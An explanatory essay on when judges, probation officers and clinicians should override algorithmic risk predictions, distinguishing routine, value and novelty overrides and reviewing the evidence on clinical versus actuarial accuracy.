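# When to override an algorithm: unfamiliar cases, different values and routine predictions

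## What an override is, and three reasons for making one

Courts, hospitals, lenders and welfare agencies use statistical predictions to help make decisions about individual people. A judge sees a score for the chance that a defendant will miss a court date, and a doctor sees an alert that a prescription may harm a patient. In most of these settings, a person makes the final decision. An override is that person's decision to act against a prediction or recommendation in a given case.

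Both the tools and the overrides are common. More than 60% of Americans live in places whose courts use risk assessment tools before trial, according to 2019 figures in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, by Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025). In medicine, *Learning from Disagreement*, by Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026), cites a review in which clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of medication alerts, depending on the study. It is much less clear whether overrides help. *Man and Machine*, by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), surveyed research on risk tools in criminal courts and found that judges often override them, but found little evidence on when this improves a decision. The psychologist Paul Meehl asked in 1957 when people should use their heads instead of the formula. Any answer has to start from the reason for the override, because people overrule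 predictions on quite different grounds.

### From past cases to a recommendation

An actuarial prediction is one that a fixed rule computes from the outcomes of similar past cases. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) describes the basic procedure of finding past cases that resemble the new one and using the share in which the outcome occurred as the probability for the new case. If *x* is the recorded facts about a defendant (the inputs), and *q(x)* is the share of past defendants with those facts who missed court, then the predicted probability that the next defendant with facts *x* will miss court is *q(x)*. This assumes that the future will be like the past.

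Pure counting soon leaves too few cases in each group. Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, calculated that reducing every recorded fact about New York defendants to a yes or a no would still leave 134,062 distinct combinations, with about four cases in each. Practical tools therefore compress the facts, either with a fitted statistical model or with a short list of points.

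The Public Safety Assessment, which many American courts use, takes the second route. APPR's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), a fact sheet from the organisation that supports the tool, lists the points used to predict whether someone will miss court. A pending charge and an earlier conviction add one point each. One missed hearing in the past two years adds two points, and two or more add four. A missed hearing from longer ago adds one. Someone with a pending charge, an earlier conviction and two recent missed hearings has six points, which puts them in the fifth of six risk groups. *Evidence to Move Forward* (Lovins and Magnuson, 2026) reports on how often people in each group missed court, using 7,077 people in Multnomah County, Oregon. In the fifth group 43.6% did, compared with 14.5% in the lowest.

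A figure like 43.6% describes a group, and Lovins and Magnuson warn that the tool does not provide the actual probability for any single person. The psychologist Gordon Allport went much further in a 1942 passage that Recht quotes. He argued that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, a particular delinquent from a broken home does not necessarily have an 80% chance of doing so, because the pattern of his own life determines what he will do. Ten years later, the epidemiologist Bradford Hill heard a similar complaint from doctors. He replied that if each patient were truly unique, the doctor's experience of other patients would be as useless as the statistician's table. Anyone who predicts what a person will do, with or without a formula, relies on other people's cases.

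To turn a probability into a recommendation, a system needs a threshold, the predicted probability at which the recommended action changes. Liu and colleagues write the rule as "act if *R(x)* > *t*", where *R(x)* is the predicted risk and *t* the threshold. They say *t* usually comes from either a limit on resources, such as the number of places in a programme, or a judgement about how bad one kind of error is compared with the other. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi argue that whether a 35% risk of reoffending should count as high is a normative question rather than an empirical one. Better data on defendants would make the 35% estimate more precise but would not determine where to set the threshold.

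The Public Safety Assessment separates the prediction from the rule for acting on it. According to APPR's *About the Public Safety Assessment*, the assessment recommends neither release nor detention, and each locality writes its own table to turn scores into suggested conditions of release. In Multnomah County, the table ranges from no monitoring to weekly phone calls with a possible monthly visit, and judges there do not use the scores to decide whom to detain. Other systems deliver the score and the rule together, so a person who rejects the result may be objecting to either one.

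### One release, three reasons

This example is invented, and its bail tool is cruder than the real one. The tool estimates a 35% chance that a defendant will miss court. It recommends detention above 30%, so it recommends detaining him. Three judges consider the case separately, and each releases him.

One judge has just learned that the defendant will be in hospital for months and will join his hearings by video from the ward, so he is very unlikely to miss them. A second judge accepts the 35% estimate but thinks that a 30% line gives too little weight to the job and home the defendant would lose in jail. A third judge accepts the line and knows only what is in the file, but she reads the same facts that the tool used and feels that 35% is too high.

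The judge with only the file is making a *routine override*. She is second-guessing the prediction in a routine case, one like those the model learned from (machine learning researchers call this "in-distribution"). Her feeling about this man commits her to a claim about other defendants. If 35% is too high for him on these facts, then either fewer than 35% of defendants with such facts miss court, or something in the file identifies a safer group that the tool has failed to separate. Someone with enough past cases could check both possibilities.

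The judge who worries about the job and the home is making a *value override*. She accepts the prediction but rejects the goal or trade-off built into the recommendation. She would release this man even if the 35% were exactly right, and a tool with the same data and a 40% threshold would have recommended release. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe strict judges as more willing to jail people who would have stayed out of trouble, and lenient judges as more willing to release people who will not. Preferring one error to the other is not in itself a mistake in prediction. A value override can also serve the decision-maker's own interests. Singh and colleagues describe a doctor who refers a heart patient to a specialist instead of starting the recommended drug. The doctor's practice earns money per visit, so the referral pays, and the doctor may have no doubts about the drug.

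The judge who knows about the hospital is making a *novelty override*, which is an override made because the model's past data do not cover the case (the case is unfamiliar, or "out-of-distribution"). She can accept that 35% of defendants with this man's record miss court and still override the model, because hardly any of those defendants were in the hospital when they were due in court. She has *private information*, meaning facts that the person has and the model was not given. Meehl's standard example was a broken leg, a rare and plain fact that obviously invalidates a prediction.

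Private information does not always make a case unfamiliar. Suppose a judge releases the man because he seemed sorry. The tool has no input for remorse, but the past defendants included both sorry and unrepentant people, so the 35% already averages over them. The case is still routine, and the judge has added a cue of a kind that is only sometimes useful. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) found suggestive evidence that doctors could tell higher-risk emergency patients from lower-risk ones even when the patients were identical on all nine inputs of a standard risk score. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi count expressions of remorse among the facts a judge may usefully add, and demeanour and fatigue among the noise that can distort her prediction. A judge may find it hard to tell which of these is influencing her. The hospital admission is different because it is rare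 and easy to confirm, and its effect is large enough to take the man out of the group the 35% is based on.

### Three ways a case can be unfamiliar

The hospital case is unfamiliar because a decisive fact is missing from the inputs. Singh and colleagues give a medical equivalent in which a patient tells the doctor that he has not been taking his medicine, but the chart does not show it. The inputs are accurate but incomplete, and the case looks ordinary on paper.

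A case can also be unfamiliar because its inputs lie outside the range the model learned from. According to *Public Safety Assessment Risk Factor and Outcome Definitions* (2018), the Public Safety Assessment is meant for people arrested in the community, and courts should not use it for someone charged with an offence while already in prison, such as an inmate who assaults a guard. The points would still add up to a score, but that score would not be based on comparable cases. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) makes the mathematical point that training data containing no inputs of a given kind do not determine the link between those inputs and the outcome. Many different rules fit the past cases equally well but give different predictions for the new one.

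A change in the mix of cases is less serious if the link between inputs and outcomes stays the same. Researchers call this covariate shift. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model that learned from daytime images and then has to work at night. If a court starts to see more defendants with two missed hearings, a model that learned from many such defendants can still make sound predictions about them. It is more likely to err when it learned from few or no cases like the new ones.

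Finally, the link between inputs and outcomes may have changed, which researchers call concept shift. If a county starts a service to support people awaiting trial, defendants may be rearrested less often than earlier defendants with the same records. A tool built on the older cases would then overstate their risk. Liu and colleagues report that Koepke and Robinson called such outputs "zombie predictions" in 2018. Recht writes that medical risk scores may stay unchanged for decades even though they lose their accuracy within years.

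These three problems show up in different ways. The inputs don't reveal a missing fact, so someone who knows it has to raise it. Inputs outside the learned range are visible in the file, and software can flag them. A changed link shows up only in the outcomes of many recent cases. It affects every similar defendant, so a judge who suspects it has reason to correct or withdraw the tool, but no particular reason to release this man and detain the next. The opposite error is also possible with all three problems. Every case differs from earlier ones in some respect, so someone can wrongly treat a routine case as unfamiliar, which is a *false alarm*.

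### Why a single success rate misleads

Counting how many released defendants come to court is a poor test of whether judges override the tool well. Suppose, in another invented example, that judges release 100 defendants against the tool's advice, each with a 35% predicted risk of missing court. If the prediction is accurate and the judges add nothing to it, 65 defendants will still appear, so most of the overrides will look like successes.

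The meaning of a 65% appearance rate depends on why the judges overrode the tool. For judges who thought 35% was too high, it means the tool was right. For judges who relied on facts like the hospital admission, it is a poor result, since nearly everyone in their group should have appeared. For judges who objected to the 30% line, it is what they expected, and it doesn't show whether they were right to accept that risk.

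Pooling the releases hides all of this. Suppose 20 of the 100 releases rest on decisive facts missing from the file, and all 20 defendants appear. The other 80 rest on a second reading of the file, and 52 of those defendants appear, as the tool predicted. The total is 72, seven more than the tool's figure implies. The whole gain comes from the 20 cases in which the judges knew something that was not in the file, but a court that looked only at the total might conclude that its judges read files better than the tool does.

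Singh and colleagues, who work for a company that runs a clinical AI platform, describe the same danger in medicine. In their illustration, 35 of 50 doctors decline to start a recommended heart drug because they have never prescribed it and doubt their own skill. A system that treated every override as evidence against the drug would stop recommending it, although the recommendation was right. Their scheme has five categories, which cover private information, disagreement on the same information, lack of time, clinic rules and lack of skill. A doctor can override for any of the last three reasons without disputing the prediction, the threshold for acting on it or the model's fit to the case. The scheme is still a proposal, and they have not yet reported a test of it.

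It is difficult to tell after the fact why a judge overrode an algorithm. *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2022) shows that a record of decisions and outcomes cannot, without further assumptions, reveal whether a judge predicts badly, has different preferences or knows something extra. If a judge releases more young defendants than the model recommends, she may underestimate their risk, want to spare the young, or have learned something in the courtroom. Some set of preferences or private facts will fit almost any pattern of choices. To tell the reasons apart, researchers have to assume that certain facts affect a judge's predictions but not her preferences. A court can be more direct and ask her for her reason when she decides.

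Her answer may contain more than one reason. Rambachan and Ludwig give the example of a defendant's family circumstances, which may change both the chance that he misses court and the harm that detention would do. The job in the bail example could also matter in both ways, because he would lose it in jail and it keeps him in town. The stated reason may also not be the real one. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) notes that judges may override because they have information the model lacks or because they rely on stereotypes, and a judge may not be aware of the stereotype.

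Two questions can separate most of the judge's mixed reasons. Would she still release him if the 35% estimate were correct? If so, she disagrees with the line or the goal. Would she still release him if the 30% line were correct? If so, she disputes the estimate, and she can then say whether she knows something that makes him unlike the past cases or has only read the file differently. A judge who answers yes to both is making two claims, and evidence for one does not support the other.

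## Start from the prediction: why routine overrides lose accuracy

A judge who reads the file and decides that 35% is too high is making a claim about a kind of case courts have seen many times. Arithmetic gives us a reason to expect her to do worse than the tool, and people in her position mostly have done worse in about a century of studies. This section starts with the arithmetic because it shows how much she would need to know to do better.

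### The arithmetic of a group rate

Recht adapts a standard argument from decision theory, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. It begins with a scoring rule, *S(p, y)*, where *p* is the prediction for one person and *y* is 1 if the outcome occurred and 0 if it did not. A forecaster's result is the average score over all *N* people. Two people with the same recorded facts *x* must receive the same prediction, since the forecaster has nothing else to tell them apart.

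Recht then sorts the people into groups with identical facts. If a group has *n(x)* members and the outcome occurred for a share *q(x)* of them, the forecaster's average score is

average score = sum over all groups of (*n(x)*/*N*) × [*q(x)* · *S(p(x)*, 1) + (1 − *q(x)*) · *S(p(x)*, 0)]

The expression in square brackets contains only the group's rate and the group's prediction, so the best prediction for the group depends only on *q(x)*, whatever the scoring rule. With the Brier score, the squared error (*p* − *y*)², the best prediction is *q(x)* itself. The same is true of every "proper" scoring rule, meaning one that gives forecasters their best expected score when they state the probability they believe.

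Suppose an outcome occurs for 75% of people in a group. A forecaster who says 0.75 for everyone is off by 0.25 for three-quarters of them and by 0.75 for the rest, so her average squared error is 0.1875. If she moves to 0.95 without real information, this rises to 0.2275. Moving down to 0.55 raises it by the same amount. In general, if the group's rate is *q* and she forecasts *p* for everyone, her average squared error is *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)². The first part is uncertainty that nobody with these facts can remove, and the second is the error added by moving away from the group's rate. Doubling the size of the move quadruples this added error.

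Adjusting a prediction based on real information can improve accuracy, but the information has to be fairly good. Suppose the forecaster picks out some members of the group as riskier than the rest and raises their predictions from 0.75 to 0.95. This improves accuracy only if the outcome occurs for more than 85% of the people she picked. If it occurs for 80% of them, she was right that they were riskier, but she has still made the predictions worse. Similarly, a judge can lose accuracy by giving too much weight to a sound hunch about a defendant.

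Overrides do more harm when the prediction is yes or no. Predicting "yes" for everyone in the 75% group is right 75% of the time. If someone reverses a random fifth of those predictions, the reversed ones are right only 25% of the time, and overall accuracy falls to 65%. Reversals improve accuracy only if the person making them can pick out people in the group whose chance of the outcome is below 50%.

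The derivation proves that the best possible rule for a given set of facts is a statistical rule, but it doesn't prove that any particular tool comes close to that rule. Nobody knows *q(x)* for new cases in advance, so a tool has to use the rates from old ones. Recht lists several ways to build a bad tool, including using too few inputs, using too many and handling missing data poorly. A judge with the same file could in principle beat a tool like that, though how often people do so is an empirical question.

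### A century of comparisons

The earliest study Meehl found was about parole. In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess picked 21 facts about prisoners in Illinois, such as age, type of offence and whether the man had ever held a job. He scored each one 0 or 1 and added them up. Of the 68 men with at least 16 favourable facts, one committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men who had fewer than five.

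Burgess also compared his sum with the forecasts of two prison psychiatrists for 1,000 men who had come before the parole board. According to Recht, the psychiatrists could call a case uncertain, while the sum gave an answer for everyone. Among the men they expected to succeed, the psychiatrists were right 85% and 80% of the time, and the sum was right 86% of the time. Among the men they expected to fail, the psychiatrists were right 30% and 51% of the time, and the sum was right 51% of the time. The sum roughly matched the better psychiatrist on each task, and each psychiatrist did worse than the sum on at least one.

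Later reviews also found that statistical methods usually predict at least about as well as clinicians. Meehl's 1954 book reviewed 20 studies, and in all but one the statistical method did about as well as the clinician or better. His 1957 article counted 27 studies, of which 17 favoured the statistical method, 10 were about equal and none favoured the clinician. In 2000, William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 predictions. According to Recht, statistical methods were at least five percentage points more accurate in 46% of them, the two were within about five points in 48%, and clinicians were clearly better in less than 6%. In 2006, Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues compiled 48 predictions, of which 52% favoured statistics, 38% were comparable and 10% favoured clinicians.

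Ties make up a large part of this record, but a tie gives little reason to override, because the extra effort did not improve accuracy. According to Palo Alto University's *What Do Recent Meta-Analyses Reveal About the Comparison of Structured Professional Judgment*, an overview for forensic psychologists, Ægisdóttir and colleagues found that statistical methods had an average advantage of 13%, and of 17% when predicting violent or criminal behaviour.

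The older evidence on crime was weaker than its reputation. Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues (2021), in *Do Structured Risk Assessments Predict Violent, Any, and Sexual Offending Better*, examined nine systematic reviews of structured assessments and unstructured judgment. None had directly compared risk tools with unstructured judgment. Two-thirds of the underlying studies dated from the 1980s or earlier, and 89% had serious flaws that created a high risk of bias. Instead of measuring predictions, many treated a decision to release someone as a forecast that he would not reoffend, although a board may have other reasons to release a man it considers risky.

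Several of the same researchers then made the missing comparison in *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments* (Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues, 2025). They registered their plan in advance and included only studies that had tested both methods directly. Across 31 studies with 45,673 judgments of risk, the tools predicted violent, sexual and general offending significantly better than unstructured judgment did. The result held after the researchers allowed for risk of bias and for differences in population and setting. This is the best evidence on the general question for criminal justice, because it reaches the same answer as the earlier reviews without their main defect.

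Some exceptions help explain why people usually predict less accurately than algorithms. In a 2018 experiment by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid, untrained people recruited online predicted reoffending about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial risk tool. They learned after each of 50 predictions whether they had been right, feedback that judges and psychologists almost never get. When Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment without feedback in 2020, the tools were significantly more accurate than people. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi add that such experiments give people a short, clean description, while real judges work from police reports, victim statements and clinical notes.

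They also describe a study in which recommendations from the Public Safety Assessment misclassified more defendants than judges working alone did, and produced more false positives for reoffending. This suggests that the recommendations on cash bail were too harsh. However, a recommendation combines a prediction with a threshold, so the result may reflect the choice of threshold as much as errors in the predictions.

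The less accurate method is unstructured judgment, in which the assessor chooses the facts, weighs them and reaches a conclusion unaided. Many forensic psychologists use a middle method called structured professional judgment. They rate a fixed list of risk factors that research supports, then form their own view of the overall risk. Palo Alto University's overview cites a 2011 review of 68 studies, covering 25,980 people, which found that this approach predicted violence about as well as actuarial tools. People can evidently combine facts well enough when they have to consider the same relevant facts every time.

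The tools are still not very accurate, and the case for starting from their predictions rests on how they compare with the alternative. In a 2012 meta-analysis that the overview also describes, only 41% of the people whom tools classed as high risk for violence went on to commit a violent offence, although 91% of those classed as low risk did not. Tool designers also tend to report predictive performance about twice as high as independent studies find.

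### When officers change the risk level

Most of the studies above compare a person with a formula, each working alone. A person who can override the formula sees its answer first and departs from it only in some cases. Researchers have tested whether people choose those cases well, mainly in probation and prisons, where many risk tools let an officer move an offender to a higher or lower risk level.

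Studies of risk tools usually report the AUC, short for "area under the curve". If one person who reoffended and one who did not are picked at random, the AUC is the chance that the tool gave the higher risk to the one who reoffended, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is a perfect ranking. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so officers who are more cautious than the tool don't lower it if they raise everyone's risk by the same amount. They lower it when they put people in the wrong order or give the same score to people whom the tool had scored differently.

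*A scoping review and meta-analyses of clinical override use* (2025) gathered 21 studies of eight risk tools for adult and young offenders. In the studies that analysed overridden offenders separately, the AUC fell from .674 (95% confidence interval .638 to .711) before the override to .593 (.540 to .646) after it. This means the tools ranked about 67 in 100 pairs of offenders correctly, while the officers' revised levels ranked about 59 correctly. The overrides removed nearly half of the tools' advantage over a coin toss in the cases where officers thought they could improve on the tools.

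The largest single study, *Risk Assessment Overrides* (Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues, 2020), shows how this happens. It followed 259,571 people under US federal supervision. Probation officers had scored them on 15 risk factors and placed each in one of four levels. Officers overrode the level for 27,480 people, or 10.6%, and nearly always raised it. The table gives the share of these 27,480 people whom police rearrested within two years, grouped first by the tool's level and then by the officer's.

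| Risk level | Rearrested, by the tool's level | Rearrested, by the officer's level |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 7.0% of 12,766 | 9.7% of 175 |
| Low/moderate | 18.7% of 9,452 | 7.5% of 5,503 |
| Moderate | 27.9% of 5,229 | 16.9% of 4,801 |
| High | 18.2% of 33 | 16.9% of 17,001 |

The tool had separated people with a 7% rearrest rate from people with a 28% rate. After the overrides, nearly half of the first group and almost all of the second were in the top level. People there were no more likely to be rearrested than people one level down. The AUC for the overridden cases fell from .67 to .56.

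That drop overstates the harm done by individual judgment, because it mixes two practices. A little under half of the overrides applied a policy on people convicted of sex offences, and 93% of those people went to the highest level. The AUC for them fell from .66 to .51, which is close to chance. Some officers defended the policy as erring on the side of caution, which is an argument about which errors are worse. Others doubted that a general tool would work for sex offenders, but its original levels ranked them about as well as they ranked other offenders whose levels were overridden. The discretionary overrides, in which an officer judged a particular person, come much closer to what this report calls routine overrides. Their AUC fell from .67 to .63. This loss was modest, but it occurred even though a supervisor had to approve each override and the officer had to justify it in writing.

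The officers' justifications partly explain the result. They most often cited drug or alcohol abuse (25.1% of cases), which the tool already scores. More than half of the reasons repeated factors already in the score, including criminal history and trouble finding work. Cohen and colleagues call this double counting. The officer sees a serious drug problem, feels that the score gives it too little weight, and counts it again. As in the Brier example, she moves the prediction without new information. Other reasons had little to do with risk. For example, some officers raised the level because a condition such as location monitoring would mean more work for them.

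A correct override to a higher level could look like a mistake if the closer supervision at that level keeps people from being rearrested. Cohen and colleagues reply that the overall rearrest rate was 15.0% whether they grouped people by the tool's levels or by the officers', but the total could not have differed because both groupings contain the same people. An earlier study of 58,524 federal assessments offers better evidence. It found that people with overrides were rearrested at similar rates to others whom the tool had placed at the same original level. Closer supervision could have almost exactly cancelled extra danger that officers had spotted, but it is simpler to suppose that on average there was little extra danger to spot.

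Studies of other systems have mostly found that overrides reduce accuracy too. *An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory* (Orton, Hogan and Wormith, 2021) covered 40,539 people in Ontario. Officers overrode the tool in 15.4% of cases, raising the risk level in 94.1% of those, and the adjusted levels generally predicted reoffending less well. A study of 3,646 people in Canada also found a lower AUC after overrides, even though most of them reduced the risk level, so excess caution does not fully explain the loss. In a study of 11,008 young people in Ohio, accuracy also fell, but by too little to rule out chance.

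Frechette and Lussier (2021), in *Betting Against the Odds*, mention one study in which overrides improved the predictions, but it included only 19 overridden offenders. In a later study of the same tool, with 38,689 people, the AUC was .456 for the override and .740 for the actuarial score. They also note that overrides tend to cluster at scores just below or just above a cutoff between risk levels. A person that close to a cutoff could easily have landed on the other side, but so could everyone else with the same score, so the closeness gives an officer no reason to move that person in particular.

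### A more accurate model does not cure the problem

The tools in these studies are weak predictors, and officers might defer more to a strong one. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, tested this with lie detection, a task at which people do little better than chance. Each of 373 participants read ten short accounts of events such as a car accident or a stay in hospital, half of them true. Each account came with a verdict from what participants believed was an AI system, on a scale from certain lie to certain truth. Participants then gave their own verdict on the same scale.

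The AI was simulated, so the researchers could set its accuracy. Its verdicts were right 89% of the time for some participants and 54% for others, and participants knew which version they had. The accurate version had an AUC of .90 on its own, but people who saw its verdicts reached only .76. People with the weak version reached .57, which was not significantly different from that AI's own .54. Those with the accurate version did far better, so they were clearly using its advice, but they would have done better still by copying it.

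Participants departed from the AI most when it was confident that someone was lying. On the 100-point scale, they moved accusations about 19 points towards truth on average, but moved verdicts of truth only about 5 points towards lying. The more a participant believed he was better than the AI at spotting lies, the further he tended to depart from it. Part of the effect of confidence may come from the scale, since a verdict at one end can move in only one direction, but that would not explain why people resisted accusations so much more than verdicts of truth. Loconte and colleagues suggest that people assume honesty by default and dislike calling someone a liar. If so, some participants let their wish to avoid a false accusation influence their answer to a factual question. A judge who lets a similar wish influence her estimate of risk will report a lower risk than she otherwise would, and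 she may not notice that she has done so.

An earlier experiment by Bennett Kleinberg and Bruno Verschuere found a starker result. Their model detected lies with 69% accuracy, but when people could overrule it or adjust its verdicts within limits, accuracy fell to about chance. Both experiments used members of the public and short written statements, so the size of the loss may not carry over to professionals. The participants had also read nothing that justified much confidence in their own judgment, as is normal in a routine override.

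### Does scoring by averages rig the contest?

Recht accepts the empirical record but doubts that it should impress people as much as it does. He argues that once both sides agree to judge predictions by their average score, the scoring rule determines the best procedure, which is statistical. He calls this "metrical determinism". Meehl's contest is also limited to questions with a short list of possible outcomes and facts in a form that a machine can read. It can include "Will he miss court?" but not "What would help him keep his job and get to court?" Meehl thought clinical skill was indispensable for open-ended questions like the second. He also expected clinicians to keep supplying some of the data, for instance by observing and recording a patient's expression.

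Much of this objection is right. An average score covers only the outcome someone chose to measure. If a tool predicts missed hearings, the comparison leaves out the jobs that defendants lose in jail, and a judge who cares about those jobs may look inaccurate because she is pursuing a different goal. Recht also points to harms that no score for single predictions would reveal. Practitioners who constantly defer to an app may lose their expertise, and following rules all day makes people complacent.

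The charge of rigging goes too far, though. The derivation limits how accurately anyone can predict from a given set of facts, but real tools fall short of that limit. Burgess gave a man's age and his work history equal weight, which is very unlikely to have been the best use of them, so a psychiatrist could have done better with the same file. Clinicians clearly did better in less than 6% of the comparisons that Grove and colleagues collected, and that is a finding about clinicians rather than a result of how the contest was defined. In the override studies, probation officers could also use anything they had learned from interviewing people and investigating their circumstances. The derivation does not predict that they would do worse than the tool under those conditions, but on average they did.

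Meehl agreed that a clinician might notice something that the formula misses, such as a broken leg. But he argued that "this patient is different" is itself a kind of prediction, and anyone can count how often it comes true, so "always the actuary will have the final word." In an invented example, a psychiatrist sees 200 patients, each with a 75% predicted risk of relapse, and says that 40 of them are different and will stay well. At the predicted risk, 30 of those 40 would relapse. If only 12 do, she was right about 28 of them and the clinic should listen to her. If 26 relapse, she was right about only 14, and the clinic would have done better to ignore her.

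Someone who rejects averages altogether will reject this test, which also relies on them. But that person has no way to tell a psychiatrist with real insight from one who is only confident. The practical difficulties are more serious. A clinician who rarely marks a patient as different will take years to build a record, and the count works only if she commits to her judgment before the outcome is known and everyone agrees on what a relapse is.

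For a routine case with an agreed outcome, Meehl's conclusion holds. A judge should start from the prediction, and if she has only reread the file, she should leave it unchanged unless her own record shows that her changes help. Recht's objection still applies where people dispute which outcome to predict, or where the question has no short list of answers. Some overrides could also have been good, because the AUC of .593 combines changes that officers made to risk levels for every reason. It could obscure a few officers who knew something decisive among many who counted the same drug problem twice.

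## Check whether the case is really different

A probation officer who raises an algorithm's risk level for someone has usually noticed something that seems to make the case different. Sometimes she is right, but a striking fact can feel decisive to her even when it is ordinary. Routine cases also greatly outnumber exceptions, so even if she mistakes only a small share of them for exceptions, those errors can cancel the benefit of the real exceptions she catches.

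### The broken leg and the veteran

Meehl's example of a real exception is a broken leg. In Recht's retelling, an actuarial table gives Professor Glotz a 90% chance of going to the cinema on any Friday. Anyone who knows that he has a broken leg this Friday should lower that chance to almost nothing.

In his 1957 article, Meehl gave four reasons why the leg justifies overriding the table. A broken leg is an objective fact that anyone can establish with very little error. Its effect is nearly certain, and a huge number of past cases support it. The effect also holds across all kinds of people, whatever their occupation. Finally, nobody needs a doubtful theory to predict that someone with a broken leg won't go to the cinema. A *broken-leg fact* is a rare fact that meets these four conditions. The situation of the defendant who will join his hearings by video from a hospital ward comes close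 to meeting them all.

Meehl contrasted the professor with a veteran he called Jones. A formula gives Jones a .75 chance of success, but the clinic's staff want to predict failure because of a theory about mother-figures. Their reason meets none of the four conditions. Calling someone a mother-figure to Jones is an interpretation that another clinician might not share. Nobody has measured how strongly a mother-figure affects the outcome, or whether the effect is the same for other patients. The argument also depends on a theory that many psychologists would dispute.

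The staff could still be right about Jones. Their theory picks out a subgroup of patients, and as with any yes-or-no prediction, reversing the formula's prediction for that subgroup reduces errors only if its members succeed less than half the time. If their success rate is 60%, the staff have noticed something real, because these patients do worse than the 75% the formula predicts. But reversing the prediction for 100 of them would produce 60 errors instead of 40.

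A few similar cases can't establish that the success rate is below half. Suppose the clinic's files contain three earlier patients like Jones, and all three failed. If such patients succeed half the time, three failures in a row would happen one time in eight. Even with a success rate of 63%, it would happen about one time in twenty.

The way people find such cases weakens the evidence further. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993), in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, point out that someone who already knows the outcome can search the past for a cause and find a convincing one without noticing the people who had the same history but a different outcome. To test the theory about Jones, the staff would have to define the subgroup first, then count everyone in it, including the patients who did well.

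An ordinary case can easily look exceptional, as Dawes saw when he helped choose graduate students at the University of Oregon. The psychology department planned to reject all applicants whose grades and test scores fell below a set line. During a trial year, Dawes told his colleagues that they would see only applicants above the line, but he included some from below it who seemed to have a special strength. His colleagues didn't notice, and they rated none of these applicants high enough for a chance of admission. For each one, someone above the line had a comparable strength. Someone who had read only the low-scoring files could easily have mistaken these strengths for broken-leg facts.

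### How many false alarms an override can bear

The same reasoning gives a general rule for a reviewer who searches many cases for exceptions. Suppose a formula makes yes-or-no predictions, and exceptions make up a share *p* of all cases. The formula is wrong in every exception and right with probability *a* in routine cases. The reviewer reverses the prediction whenever she thinks a case is an exception. She catches a share *h* of the real exceptions and wrongly flags a share *f* of the routine cases.

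Each exception she catches turns an error into a correct prediction, so her gain per case is *p* · *h*. Each false alarm turns a correct prediction into an error with probability *a*, but with probability 1 − *a* the formula was wrong anyway and she corrects it by luck. The average loss from a false alarm is the difference between these two, which is 2*a* − 1. False alarms occur in a share (1 − *p*) · *f* of all cases, so overriding pays when

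*p* · *h* > (1 − *p*) · *f* · (2*a* − 1)

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 cases, 10 are exceptions, and the formula is right in 90% of the other 990. The reviewer catches 80% of the exceptions, so she corrects 8. The table shows how the result depends on how often she wrongly flags routine cases.

| Routine cases wrongly flagged | Number flagged | Net errors added by false alarms | Overall result |
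|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 19.8 | 15.8 | about 8 more errors |
| 1% | 9.9 | 7.9 | about even |
| 0.5% | 5.0 | 4.0 | about 4 fewer errors |

A reviewer who correctly leaves 98% of routine cases alone and catches most of the exceptions would still do more harm than good here. If the formula were weaker, she could make more mistakes without doing net harm. If it were right in only 60% of routine cases, the break-even rate would rise from about 1% to about 4%, because reversing a less accurate prediction does less harm on average. The rule also assumes that her false alarms are spread evenly across routine cases. They would do less damage if she mostly flagged cases the formula was likely to get wrong anyway.

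Nobody knows the share of exceptions in advance, but a reviewer can count how many of the cases she flags turn out to be real exceptions. In this example, overriding is more accurate than following the formula if more than 44% of them are. At exactly that share, the formula would be right in 90% of the remaining 56%, or half of all the cases she flagged. The same 50% threshold applies to Jones.

Two of Meehl's conditions correspond to parts of this rule. If a fact is objective, reviewers will seldom see it where it doesn't exist, which keeps *f* low. If its effect is nearly certain, the formula will be wrong in nearly every exception, as the rule assumes. If the effect were weaker, and the formula were still right in 30% of the exceptions the reviewer caught, the break-even rate of false alarms would fall from about 1% to 0.4%.

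The threshold for overriding changes when one kind of error does more harm than the other. If missing an exception does *k* times as much harm as an error in a routine case, the left side of the rule becomes *k* · *p* · *h*. The reviewer with a 2% false alarm rate then does more good than harm once *k* is above about 2. Suppose she is a pharmacist looking for dangerous allergies that are missing from the chart, and missing an allergy is ten times as bad as needlessly withholding a drug. She could wrongly flag up to about 10% of routine prescriptions and still do more good than harm. For Jones, unequal stakes could make overriding harder to justify. If turning away a patient who would have done well is three times as bad as treating one who won't, the staff should reverse the prediction only when the chance of success is below 25%.

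The reviewer should take these weights from the clinic or court, because substituting her own would be a value override. She can often improve her results by checking before she acts. If one phone call to the hospital rules out three-quarters of her false alarms and no real exceptions, her false alarm rate falls from 2% to 0.5%, and her overrides prevent about 4 errors instead of adding about 8.

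### Questions to ask before overriding

What the reviewer needs to check depends on why the case seems unfamiliar. When she believes that *a decisive fact is missing from the inputs*, she can ask:

- Can someone else confirm the fact? A ward can confirm a hospital admission, but nobody can confirm that a defendant will keep a promise.
- Does the fact move the chance across the threshold for nearly everyone it applies to? A fact that lowers a 75% chance to 60% doesn't justify reversing a yes-or-no prediction when both errors are equally bad.
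- Is the fact rare among the past cases? A hospital stay on the court date is, but remorse isn't.
- Do people on the other side of the threshold have it as often? This is the question that the Oregon applicants failed.

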